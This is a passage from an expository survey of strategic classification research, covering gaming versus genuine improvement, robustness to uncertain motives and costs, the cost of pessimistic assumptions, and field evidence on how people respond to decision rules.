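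Attias, Blum and colleagues point out in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) that real improvement makes learning easier here. Ordinarily a learner needs at least about 1/ε examples to bring its error rate down to ε, and never reaches zero. If people can improve by 100 points, any threshold from 600 to 700 gives zero error, so the lender only has to choose one in that range. The paper's measure of error favors the lender, though, because it leaves out the effort of a qualified person whom the rule at first rejects, which Milli and colleagues set out to measure.

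In other cases the ability to improve makes learning harder. Attias and colleagues imagine people with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those in the middle half can't move, and all are qualified except at one unknown point. Those in the top and bottom quarters are unqualified but can move to any score. The training examples will almost certainly miss the bad point. A rule that accepts more than a quarter of the scores has at least an even chance of including it, and then every unqualified person may move there and be accepted without becoming qualified. A rule that accepts fewer scores rejects too many qualified people. Either way the expected error is at least 25%, although the class of rules has a finite VC dimension and is easy to learn when nobody moves.

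The example depends on an assumption about ties. Unqualified agents don't care which accepted point they move to, and the model assumes they choose the one that hurts the learner. The model therefore still treats them partly as worst-case adversaries, even though it assumes they are self-interested.

Attias and colleagues conclude that cautious rules have an advantage when people can improve. Someone the rule wrongly rejects may still improve and get in, but when the rule wrongly accepts a profile, others change to match it. In their experiments, which simulated improvement on three real datasets and a synthetic one, cautious models often started with more errors. Those errors fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as people became able to improve more.

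### Which kind of effort a rule rewards

Most people can both game a rule and improve, and the rule affects which they choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, model this choice with an agent who divides effort among several activities, each of which raises some of the agent's features. The evaluator can't see the effort and rewards the agent only for the features.

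For example, an hour of budgeting might raise an applicant's repayment record by 3 points, and an hour of opening credit cards might raise the number of accounts by 5. If the score weighs both features equally, the applicant opens cards. If it gives the repayment record twice the weight, an hour of budgeting adds 6 to the score and an hour of opening cards adds 5, so the applicant budgets.

Suppose there is a third activity, disputing accurate entries in one's credit file, which raises the repayment record by 4 points an hour. Whatever weights the lender chooses, an hour of disputing raises the record more than an hour of budgeting, so nobody will budget. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this is the general obstacle. A rule can't encourage an activity if agents could put the same effort into other activities that raise their features more. They also show that if some reasonable rule can encourage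 the effort the evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

The lender can solve this by measuring something else. If budgeting also adds 2 points an hour to savings, a score that counts savings and the repayment record equally, and ignores cards, makes budgeting worth 5 points an hour and disputing worth 4. Audits and penalties, which a later section covers, instead make the dishonest activity riskier.

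Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that agents always push their scores as high as they can. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), agents want only to pass with reasonably high probability, and they may not fully understand the rule or how one feature affects another.

An institution may also have to encourage useful effort equally in different groups. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) calculate how much accuracy the institution loses by doing so. In their experiments, the loss was largest when the groups already differed in the features that people were supposed to improve.

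### Why the difference depends on causes

The credit example took for granted that budgeting makes people better borrowers and opening cards doesn't, but the lender's records show only which features go together with repayment. The usual way to model the distinction, as Podimata describes it, is to divide features into causal ones, whose changes affect a person's true quality, and proxies, whose changes don't.

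The school that counts books shows how hard that division is to make. Children with more books at home may do better because they grow up among books, or because educated parents both own more books and help more with homework. The two explanations can produce identical records, but buying books is an improvement under the first and gaming under the second. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. They show the same for earlier work that tried to separate good changes from bad ones through the cost function.

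The problem can still be solved, but the proof means that a lender needs something beyond its past records, such as an experiment or outside knowledge. Attias and colleagues note that a learner that can try out different decision rules has an advantage, because it can see how repayment changes when people respond to each one.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) answers Miller and colleagues' question by assuming that someone who moves to x′ becomes as likely to repay as the people who had x′ all along. Every change is then a partial improvement, and the lender can estimate its size from past records. The assumption is reasonable for training courses and paying down debt, but wrong for unread books.

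For a single score, Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best threshold then lies between the naive one and the gaming-proof one. The naive threshold sits where the chance of repayment is one half, and everyone who moves up to it lands exactly there, so they are as likely to default as to repay. A higher threshold brings in better risks, until it starts to shut out people who were already likely to repay. They also prove that the gaming-proof rule, which treats all changes as fake, never makes more errors than the naive one. A lender that can't estimate the effect of people's changes would therefore make no more errors, and perhaps fewer, by assuming they have no effect, but it would still impose the higher burden on good borrowers.

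In Shrivastava and colleagues' simulation with census data on incomes, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 40.6%, compared with 19.5% for one that anticipated only gaming and 6.4% for one that also anticipated improvement. On law school data, however, the classifier that anticipated only gaming erred 30% of the time and the ordinary one 5%. This is possible because the theorem concerns the best classifier of each kind, which training may not find. They generated the outcomes from the same assumption that their method relies on, so these figures aren't evidence that real people improve in this way.

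### Making improvement worthwhile

Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, considers a decision-maker who publishes a list of criteria, any one of which is enough for acceptance. Each person meets the criterion that is easiest for them, by honest or dishonest means. Adding a criterion can do harm, because someone who would have improved to meet a hard one may fake an easier one instead. Naggita gives an algorithm for finding the list that accepts as many qualified people as possible and no unqualified ones. If the decision-maker tolerates a limited number of unqualified people, finding the best list is NP-hard. In Naggita's experiments, more cautious rules made fewer errors, but too much caution reduced the decision-maker's utility, which is the number of qualified people accepted minus the number of unqualified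 ones.

Improvement is hardest to encourage when there is only one score and a faked point counts as much as an earned one, because the lender has no weights to adjust. If faking is easier than improving, as it usually is, a person who applies only once will always fake. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, show that repeated applications can change this, because real improvement lasts and a faked score has to be faked again.

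In the model, an earned point costs c⁺ and a faked point costs c⁻. A fraction γ of a person's real quality survives from one round to the next, and the person values a payoff in the next round at β times the same payoff now. A point earned in this round saves γ points of work in the next, which is worth βγc⁺ now. The net cost of an earned point is therefore (1 − βγ)c⁺. If this exceeds c⁻, no sequence of thresholds will lead anyone to improve. Suppose that faking costs 0.01 a point, earning costs 0.02, and β and γ are both 0.9. The net cost of an earned point is then 0.0038, so honest effort can be worthwhile even though its immediate cost is twice that of faking.

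Huang and colleagues then design a ladder of levels with rising rewards. People move up when they pass the next level's threshold and down when they fall below their current one. Each level above the first also raises people's real quality in every round, as a good mark may bring a student more attention from teachers. Suppose people keep 80% of their quality from round to round, and the second level adds 10 points a round and the third adds 20. A person on the second level can then stay at 50 points without effort, because the 10 points lost each round equal the 10 gained. A person on the third level can stay at 100.

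The thresholds should go at those points. If a threshold is lower, people fake their way past it and rely on the boost to raise their quality. If it is higher, their quality sinks back below it unless they keep working. Huang and colleagues prove that, with thresholds at these points, people climb to any chosen level by honest effort alone if the rewards are large enough and faking isn't too easy. Without the boost, there is a limit to the quality any ladder can sustain.

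They tested the idea in a simulation that took people's starting points from real credit scores and calculated everything else from the model. The design worked well when the lender knew what its applicants were like. When the lender overestimated by 10% how much quality people retain, it lost 82% of its utility and everyone ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 30% reduced its utility by only 0.2%. Overestimating people's patience by 10% reduced it by 33%, and underestimating the cost of honest effort by 30% reduced it by 15% and left 99% of people gaming. In each damaging case, the lender set thresholds for people more capable or more patient than its actual applicants, who responded by gaming. A lender that is unsure about its applicants does better to assume that their skills fade faster, that they care less about the future and that honest work is harder for them than it would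 otherwise estimate.

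## Sets of possible motives and the price of pessimism

A learner usually has only partial knowledge of what the people it deals with want. A bank that reads handwritten cheques by machine can't tell which digit a fraudster will alter, but it can be fairly sure that someone paying in a forged cheque wants a digit misread as a higher one. Ehrenberg and colleagues developed a way to use such partial knowledge, so that the learner doesn't have to assume either a single motive or pure malice.

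### Training against the worst motive in a set

Their opponent has a utility u(y, ŷ), which depends on the true label y and the label ŷ that the classifier predicts. For ten digits, it is a table with ten rows and ten columns. The opponent alters each input, within a limit on the size of the change, to make u(y, ŷ) as high as possible. The learner doesn't know u, but it specifies a set U of utilities that it considers possible, which Ehrenberg and colleagues call an incentive uncertainty set. It then looks for the classifier f that minimises

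max { expected error of f when the opponent acts on u : u in U }

This is the worst-case formula again, except that the members of U are motives instead of alterations. Ehrenberg and colleagues call the method strategic training. Its caution depends on U:

| What U contains | Errors the learner guards against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the zero utility | None, as the opponent has no reason to act | Ordinary training |
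| Some possible utilities | Those that pay under at least one of them | Something in between |
| Every utility | All | Adversarial training |

The last row follows because one of the possible utilities rewards every error.

Training against each member of U separately would be slow, but a single utility can often represent the whole set. Suppose every opponent in U gets 0 from a correct prediction and either 0 or 1 from each kind of error. An imagined opponent who gets 1 from any error that at least one member of U rewards has a utility that "dominates" the set. Whenever some member of U can profit by changing an input so that it is misclassified, this opponent can too, so a classifier that withstands this opponent withstands everyone in U. For the bank, a fraudster who gains whenever a digit is misread as a higher one covers both those who want a 1 read as a 7 and those who want a 3 read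 as an 8. This shortcut can make the classifier a little more cautious, because the imagined fraudster can pursue a different aim on each cheque, an option a real one may not have.

Training then proceeds much like adversarial training, except that each step searches for the alteration that maximizes the dominating utility, which may not be the one that most damages the model.

Zhang and Evans (2018) proposed an earlier form of the idea in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They fill a similar table with the harm each kind of error does to the classifier's owner, and train the classifier so that it provably resists the harmful ones. On two collections of images, this made the classifier much more robust to harmful errors, at about the same overall accuracy as a defence that treats all errors alike. But harm to the owner is different from benefit to the attacker. *Provably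 Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) connects them by treating a zero in the table as a sign that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that error. For the bank, this reading would fail if, for example, underpaying a customer led to an expensive complaint, because the error would harm the bank but no fraudster would want to cause it.

### What knowing the motive is worth

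Ehrenberg and colleagues tested strategic training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet18, a common image classifier, labelled 93.1% of unaltered photographs correctly after ordinary training and 79.8% after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy by 13.3 percentage points if nobody attacks, a large loss compared with the few per cent lost through robust planning in the knapsack problem.

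Some of the opponents had a single target, such as getting photographs labelled as one particular class. When the learner knew the target, its accuracy against that opponent was on average 6 to 10 points higher than after adversarial training.

Vaguer knowledge also helped. In another test, the learner knew only that attacks had to cross semantic categories. An opponent might gain from passing off a truck as a horse, for example, but not from passing it off as a car. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles, so if those are the categories, 48 of the 90 possible confusions still pay. The percentages of photographs labelled correctly were:

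| Training | Opponent who must cross categories | Worst-case adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 67.4 | 45.5 |

The adversarially trained model does 21.9 points better against the narrower opponent than against an adversary, because the narrower opponent attempts less. Training with knowledge of the restriction adds another 6 points, so most of the difference between facing the two opponents does not come from training.

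The right-hand column shows results under misspecification, when the learner trains for one motive and meets another. The strategically trained model loses 12.1 points against an opponent who will accept any error, about twice what it gains when its assumption is right. If it could meet only these two opponents, strategic training has the higher expected accuracy only when the chance of meeting the narrower opponent is above about 67%. A learner less confident than that can hedge by using a weight, added by Ehrenberg and colleagues, that sets how far training also guards against opponents outside U. Hedging gives up part of the gain to reduce the loss if the assumption is wrong.

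Another way to be less pessimistic is to keep the same assumptions about motives but stop requiring the classifier to withstand every alteration. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes robustness to most alterations, which takes much less computation than adversarial training. This suits accidental changes, such as dirt on a lens, better than deliberate ones, because someone with a reason to search for the rare alteration that fools the classifier may well find it.

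### When the cost of gaming is unknown

If the learner knows what changes cost, and the costs are of the usual kind, the best accuracy it can reach is the same whether or not people game it, a result restated in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026). The lender with a threshold of 700 reached this accuracy, but only because it knew how much applicants would fake.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a learner that doesn't know the costs and must commit to one rule without a trial run. Guessing a single cost gives no guarantee, however close the guess. Suppose all good borrowers have a true score of 602 and all defaulters have 598. If the lender thinks applicants can fake up to 100 points, any threshold above 698 and up to 702 looks perfect, but if they can fake 110, every defaulter gets in. If the lender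 instead expects 110 and the truth is 100, it sets a threshold above 708, which no good borrower can reach. If 80% of applicants are defaulters, underestimating the faking gives an error rate of 80%, and overestimating it gives 20%.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a population like this exists for any two different costs in their model. A perfect rule exists for each cost, but every rule that is perfect under one does badly under the other.

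The lender made the second mistake by being cautious. When it overestimates how much people will fake, it sets the threshold too high and shuts out good borrowers who can't fake the missing points.

Such populations are contrived, so Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also calculate the damage when each group's features follow a bell curve. Suppose equal numbers of good borrowers and defaulters have scores centred on 640 and 560, with a standard deviation of 20. A lender that knows the maximum number of points applicants will add by faking errs on 2.3% of them. Their formula gives an error rate of 8% if the lender misjudges that maximum by 20 points and 25% if it misjudges it by 40.

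Small errors in estimating cost matter most for features that are easy to change. If a point costs 0.009 and the lender thinks it costs 0.01, it expects up to 100 points of faking and gets 111. If a point costs 0.001 and the lender thinks it costs 0.002, it expects 500 and gets 1,000. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's calculations, the extra error also grows quickly with the number of features, towards one half.

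Their remedy is to specify a set C of possible costs and choose the rule whose worst error over C is smallest. Suppose the lender believes applicants can fake between 80 and 120 points. A threshold of 720 assumes the most faking and wrongly rejects good borrowers with true scores from 600 to 640 if people can fake only 80. A threshold of 680 assumes the least and lets in defaulters with true scores as low as 560 if people can fake 120. At 700, the lender errs on a band of at most 20 points in either case. If applicants are spread evenly over these scores, 700 is the minimax choice, which assumes 100 points of faking rather than the maximum of 120.

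With many features, C contains many cost functions, but for a given rule they differ only in how far an applicant can raise the weighted score before the effort stops being worthwhile. This maximum depends on the rule's weights and on the costs, and is highest when the rule puts heavy weights on features that are easy to change. The algorithm therefore searches over a single number to find the most damaging cost function, adjusts the weights against it, and repeats. To make this adjustment reliable, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the error rate with a smoother measure that is never lower than the error rate, and add a penalty on weights that make manipulation easy. After T rounds, the result is within an amount proportional to 1/√T of the best achievable worst case on this measure, apart from the error due to limited data.

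As with any uncertainty set, the guarantee covers only costs in C. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld expect that performance would worsen gradually as the true cost moved outside the set, but leave this open. Widening C also makes the rule slower to compute.

The learner's own rule may also change what manipulation costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and spending moved to essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models this over two admission rounds. The college knows the costs in the first round, but in the second they can lie anywhere in a set that depends on its first rule. In simulations built partly on real admissions data, a college that accounted for this dependence did somewhat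 worse in the first round and better in the second. Its total losses fell partly because its first rule made later gaming more expensive.

A learner can also make the agents uncertain about how it will judge them. Hikri and Rosenfeld describe a firm that tells applicants its interviews will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, but doesn't say which. They assume that applicants plan for the worst, following the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, so an applicant makes an effort only if it will be enough for both tests. People who are strong in one area and weak in the other may find that this takes too much effort. The right degree of vagueness can make the learner more accurate than it would be if nobody responded, because it discourages the unqualified more than the qualified, but too much vagueness discourages both. For a given rule, adding possibilities never reduces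 the effort qualified people must make to be sure of acceptance, and can increase it.

### Overestimating an attacker's knowledge

In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) measured how much a different kind of pessimism hurts a defender. In their simulations, an attacker spreads ransomware through a randomly connected network of 50 computers and wins by controlling more than 80% of them. The defender wins by removing the attacker or by holding out long enough. The defender sees alerts, but some are false.

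Attackers and defenders learned together by trial and error in two versions of the game. The attacker's goal was the same in both, and only the assumption about its knowledge varied. In the pessimistic version, the attacker could see everything the defender saw, while in the optimistic one it could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours. After training for 3,000 games, each defender played 500 evaluation games in each version.

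The defender trained in the optimistic version did better on average across the tests. The pessimistic defender overreacted: it used 41.85% of its moves to restore computers to their original state, the most heavily penalized action, compared with 33.4% for the optimistic defender. Both did well against a scripted attacker that neither had met in training.

Part of the pessimistic defender's loss in this result seems to come from the difficulty of learning anything useful against an opponent who wins too easily, rather than from the worst-case strategy itself. If the defender had found the best strategy against a fully informed attacker, no other defender could do better at that task, whatever it lost elsewhere. Instead, it settled into limiting its losses, and training it for up to 10,000 games made it worse.

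Pessimism may also help only when the defender's beliefs are badly wrong. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) simulates a defender who positions resources according to a prior belief about the adversary's intent. Robust planning raised the minimum level of efficiency only when that belief was deceptive and led a naive planner to concentrate resources in a way the adversary could exploit. Even then, the gain was only 0.007 on the study's efficiency measure when the adversary had a 25% chance of observing the defender's plan, though it grew as the adversary observed more.

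### When the goal matters and when it doesn't

*Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020) varies the opponent's goal and strength together. Agents in a network choose between a good convention and a bad one. Linked agents get a higher payoff from agreeing on the good convention than on the bad one, and using the bad one slightly lowers an agent's payoff. The opponent attaches impostors, which always use the bad convention, to agents of its choice. A "malicious" opponent wants to minimise the agents' total payoff, whereas an "advertiser" wants as many agents as possible to use the bad convention. The designer must arrange the links before the attack.

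An advertiser and a malicious opponent would attack differently. Converting an agent with no links takes only one impostor, which suits the advertiser but does little damage. Converting a connected group takes many impostors and destroys much more value. The designer can therefore defend against an advertiser by putting all the links in a small, dense cluster and leaving the other agents as decoys. A malicious opponent would ignore the decoys and attack the cluster.

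Their formulas let us put a price on guessing the goal wrongly. Take 132 agents and 66 links. Suppose that two linked agents earn 2 each if they agree on the good convention, 1 each if they agree on the bad one and nothing if they disagree, and that using the bad convention costs an agent 0.6. Without an attack, the total payoff is 264. With an attack it is:

| Network | 100 impostors, malicious | 100 impostors, advertiser | 120 impostors, malicious | 120 impostors, advertiser |
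| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long line | 225 | 225 | 84 | 84 |
| 66 separate pairs | 158.4 | 158.4 | 136 | 136 |
| Dense cluster of 12 | 109.2 | 204 | 97.2 | 192 |

With 100 impostors, the line is the best of the three against both opponents, so the designer doesn't need to know which one it faces. With 120, a designer who prepares for a malicious opponent chooses pairs. If the opponent turns out to be an advertiser, the designer gets 136 instead of the 192 the cluster would have given, so the price of pessimism is 29% of the attainable payoff. A designer who chooses the cluster and meets a malicious opponent loses a similar share, getting 97.2 instead of 136.

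Information about the goal is therefore useful only against opponents of medium strength, which in this example means those with 107 to 181 impostors. A weaker opponent can't break the line, and against a stronger one, pairs are the best of the three designs whatever the goal. Collins and Brown prove that for weak opponents the relative loss from planning for malice shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the number of links. Their general result for the middle range compares the best payoffs attainable against each opponent, which measures less directly what a designer loses by guessing wrong.

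### When the opponent knows what the learner assumes

An opponent who works out which motives the learner has allowed for can look for errors that the learner hasn't guarded against. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) makes this point about tables of error costs, which it says an attacker may know. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested the objection on VGG, another image classifier. When the opponent knew U, accuracy was lower after strategic training than after adversarial training, at 23.8% versus 46.4% in one test and 48.5% versus 56.8% in another.

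How much this matters depends on why U excluded those errors. A fraudster who discovers that the bank often misreads 7s as 1s can't profit from it, because the misreading would reduce the payment, and knowing U doesn't change that. But if several kinds of error are profitable and the learner has only guessed which one opponents prefer, opponents who learn of the guess will switch to the others. The objection also holds if an opponent just wants to embarrass the bank and will take any error.

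Ehrenberg and colleagues also infer motives from past attacks instead of guessing them, but this gives opponents a reason to fake the evidence. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) analyses this problem for a defender with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B, and watches how often the defender guards each target before choosing one.

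If the defender knows these values, it guards A three-quarters of the time. The attacker then expects 3/4 from either target, and if it breaks the tie in the defender's favour by attacking A, the defender's expected loss is 1/4. Suppose instead that the defender learns the values by watching the attacker's choices, and the attacker behaves as if both targets were worth 1. The defender then guards each target half the time. The attacker again attacks A and now expects 3/2, and the defender's expected loss doubles to 1/2.

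Splitting the guard evenly is also the defender's maximin strategy, the one it would have used with no information about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, an attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into its maximin strategy, often by pretending that the game is zero-sum. The defender then gains nothing by learning.

The defender can counter this deception by not always playing the strategy that looks best. If it guards B 49% of the time instead of 50%, an attacker pretending to value the targets equally has to attack B to keep up the pretence. The attacker then gets about 0.5, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy of this type, and a heuristic for when the attacker's possible values are unlimited or unknown.

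They also point out that a defender who relies on fixed bounds for the attacker's values has a weaker strategy but is immune to this manipulation, because it learns nothing from the attacker's behaviour. The same should hold for an incentive uncertainty set. The bank's assumption that fraudsters want higher amounts rests on how cheques work, which fake attacks cannot change.

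## How people respond to decision rules

The worst-case and self-interest assumptions both predict how people will behave, so researchers can test them. In the evidence so far, people game rules, sometimes on a large scale, but less precisely than the best-response model predicts.

### The missing pile-up

If applicants best-responded perfectly to the lender's threshold of 700, everyone with a true score in the 600s would fake just enough to pass, and the lender would receive no applications in the 600s and many at exactly 700. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove more generally that when fully informed people best-respond to a yes-or-no rule, the distribution of their features must have a jump, unless nobody changes anything.

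American credit scores in 2003 ran from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly required 620 for a prime-rate loan, but the distribution of scores shows no visible jump at 620. Yelp, a review site, rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star. The stars affect how many customers come, and restaurants can post fake reviews, yet the distribution of ratings shows no significant jump at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks, because teachers were nudging students over them while grading. Grading reforms in 2012 largely stopped this, and the jumps disappeared, though students still had every reason to want to pass.

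The teachers fit the standard model well, since they knew the pass mark and could set the score. Students also knew the pass mark but had much less control over their scores.

Two common adjustments to the model don't remove the problem. Letting the difficulty of moving vary from person to person changes who moves, but those who move still stop at the threshold. Letting people respond approximately well spreads out the cluster at the threshold, but nobody in that model makes an effort but stops short of the threshold, so the gap below it remains.

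The smooth distribution of credit scores is weak evidence against best response, because lenders use different cut-offs and look at more than the score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. The distribution would also be smooth if nobody gamed the score.

In some places, people clearly manipulate the rules used to make decisions about them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study by Camacho and Conover of the rule that decided eligibility for a social programme in Colombia. After local officials learned the rule, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets, and of people borrowing and lending children. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census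 led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. When Chile stepped up enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish, vendors learned how the enforcement worked and became better at evading it.

These cases have real stakes, but each concerns a rule that somebody has used. A designer choosing between rules also needs to know how people would respond to untried ones.

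### Retraining when a few people don't respond

Many organisations deal with gaming by retraining, which means fitting a new rule to the applications that the last rule brought in. A rule is stable if retraining would leave it unchanged. Stable rules exist when everyone best-responds to a threshold on a single score. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no stable rule exists if a randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, never responds.

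We can see why with the lender. Suppose true scores are spread evenly on both sides of 600, and the lender eventually learns whether each applicant was a good risk, including those it rejected. It starts with a threshold of 600. Applicants from the 500s pile up at exactly 600, and nearly all of them are bad risks, so the lender raises the threshold to 601. The pile moves to 601, the lender raises the threshold again, and so on. As the threshold rises, the pile contains more good borrowers and fewer defaulters, until the two balance at about 650. If everyone responds, the lender stops there. Raising the threshold further would turn away more good borrowers than defaulters, and lowering it appears to gain nothing, because nobody is just below it.

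Now suppose that one applicant in a hundred never fakes anything. Those with scores between 600 and 650 still show up in the data, and all of them are good borrowers. The lender can accept them by lowering the threshold to 600. In its existing data, this appears to add no bad borrowers, since the people clustered at 650 were already being accepted. But once the threshold is 600, applicants from the 500s fake their way up to it, and the threshold starts to climb again.

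Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of cycle in a simulation of 100,000 people, with large swings even when almost everyone responded strategically. They conclude that the standard model is a poor basis for studying retraining, because its reassuring result holds only if everyone responds strategically.

### Applicants who misjudge the threshold

Assuming full rationality also makes the rule stricter. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider all populations in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth, and everyone accepted would still be accepted if the threshold were lower. Under mild further conditions, the most accurate threshold is highest for the fully rational population. For the lender, that threshold is 700, which also imposes the greatest social burden.

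Assuming full rationality is therefore also pessimistic, because it means expecting everyone who could gain by faking a score to do so perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that a designer with several plausible models of behaviour shouldn't pick the one that burdens people most. This moral argument isn't evidence of how people behave, but it seems a good reason to ask for such evidence before setting a threshold of 700.

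Their alternative is called noisy response. If the real threshold is θ, each person best-responds to

θ + η

where η is a random error, drawn separately for each person from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When the threshold is 700, an applicant with a true score of 620 who thinks it is 690 fakes 70 points and is rejected. Another with 605 thinks it is 715 and gives up, although 700 was within reach. People still never spend more than acceptance is worth to them, which wouldn't be true if the model added random errors directly to their features.

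The errors spread out the cluster of people at the threshold and put some people in the gap below it. They also make stable rules possible again, even if some people never respond, at least in the sense that small adjustments to the rules bring no improvement.

The effect on the best threshold can be large. Suppose that σ is 20 points and true scores are again spread evenly:

| Threshold | Everyone knows the threshold | People misjudge it |
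| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | Accepts all defaulters from the 500s | Accepts 42% of them |
| 700 | Makes no errors | Rejects 58% of good borrowers in the 600s |

Half of the people who need to fake points underestimate the threshold and fall short, and some of the others overestimate it by so much that they don't try. The lender's best threshold is then 600. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' own simulations, which use bell-shaped distributions, the best threshold and the burden both fell as people's errors grew, and also as the share of people who never respond increased.

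An obvious weakness of the model is that each person is certain of a wrong number. A real applicant who was unsure of the threshold might add a few points for safety, so fewer would fall short. Podimata notes that researchers have proposed several models of partly informed people, but none has become standard.

Noisy response has a practical advantage because σ is a single number. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest estimating it before using the rule on anyone, by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is. The limit on spending also reduces what the designer has to find out. A lender considering thresholds from 600 to 700 can ignore anyone with a true score below 500, because they can't profitably reach even 600.

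### Paying phone users in Kenya

The most direct test of a manipulation-aware rule is a field experiment in Nairobi. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes it as the first to deploy such a rule on real people. The experiment imitated digital credit, in which an app decides how much to lend based on how the applicant uses their phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Gaming was already a problem, and in one reported case a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

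Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what an app guessed about them. They recruited 1,557 adults, whose phones ran an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity. Each week every participant received a "challenge", of one of three kinds:

- In control weeks, people got a fixed payment however they used their phones.
- A simple challenge paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
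- A complex challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the person had some trait, such as a high income or above-average intelligence.

The control weeks showed how people normally behave, and the simple challenges showed how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. If the rule pays β per unit, the best response is to change by

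d = β/c

With money in cents, they estimate c at about 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A payment of one cent per text should therefore lead to about 29 extra texts a week, and one cent per call to only about two extra calls. Incoming messages were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and complicated measures, such as how much a person's talk time varied, were harder to manipulate than simple ones.

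People also differed in gaming ability, and those in the top tenth found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as those in the bottom tenth. In the model, these differences make manipulation harmful. If everyone sent 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 29 from each count and lose no information. When some people send 50 extra and others send none, the count is a less accurate measure of the trait.

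For each trait, Björkegren and colleagues fitted an ordinary rule to the control weeks, and another that accounted for manipulation. The ordinary rule for income added 0.63 shillings for each outgoing call, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The second rule kept most of the weight on calls, reduced the penalty on texts sent to 0.11 and left out texts received. It also subtracted 0.12 for each evening text, because evening texts are somewhat harder to manipulate.

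In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly decided which rule each person faced and whether to disclose it. People who saw the rule also got a calculator showing what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the traits, meaning the gap between what the rule paid someone and what it should have paid given their actual trait:

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
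| --- | --- | --- |
| Control weeks, nobody gaming | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted by the model if people know the rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When people knew the rule, the manipulation-aware version had an 11% smaller error than the ordinary one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% smaller, which could easily be chance. If nobody had gamed the rule, the manipulation-aware version would have raised the error by only about 2%. Disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23%, whereas switching to the manipulation-aware rule and disclosing that one raised it by 9%.

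The best-response model's predictions in the second row were accurate for the manipulation-aware rule but far too pessimistic for the ordinary one. The model predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, but the error rose by less than a quarter. The model was good enough to design a better rule, but a designer who relied on it to decide whether protection was worthwhile would have expected an improvement of $3.76 and got $0.51.

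People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. When the rule was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Most of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance individually, but more of the clear ones went the wrong way (21.1%) than the right way (14%) when the rule was hidden. This suggests that people shared some mistaken ideas about what the app rewarded. Noisy response wouldn't capture these shared mistakes, because its errors average out to zero.

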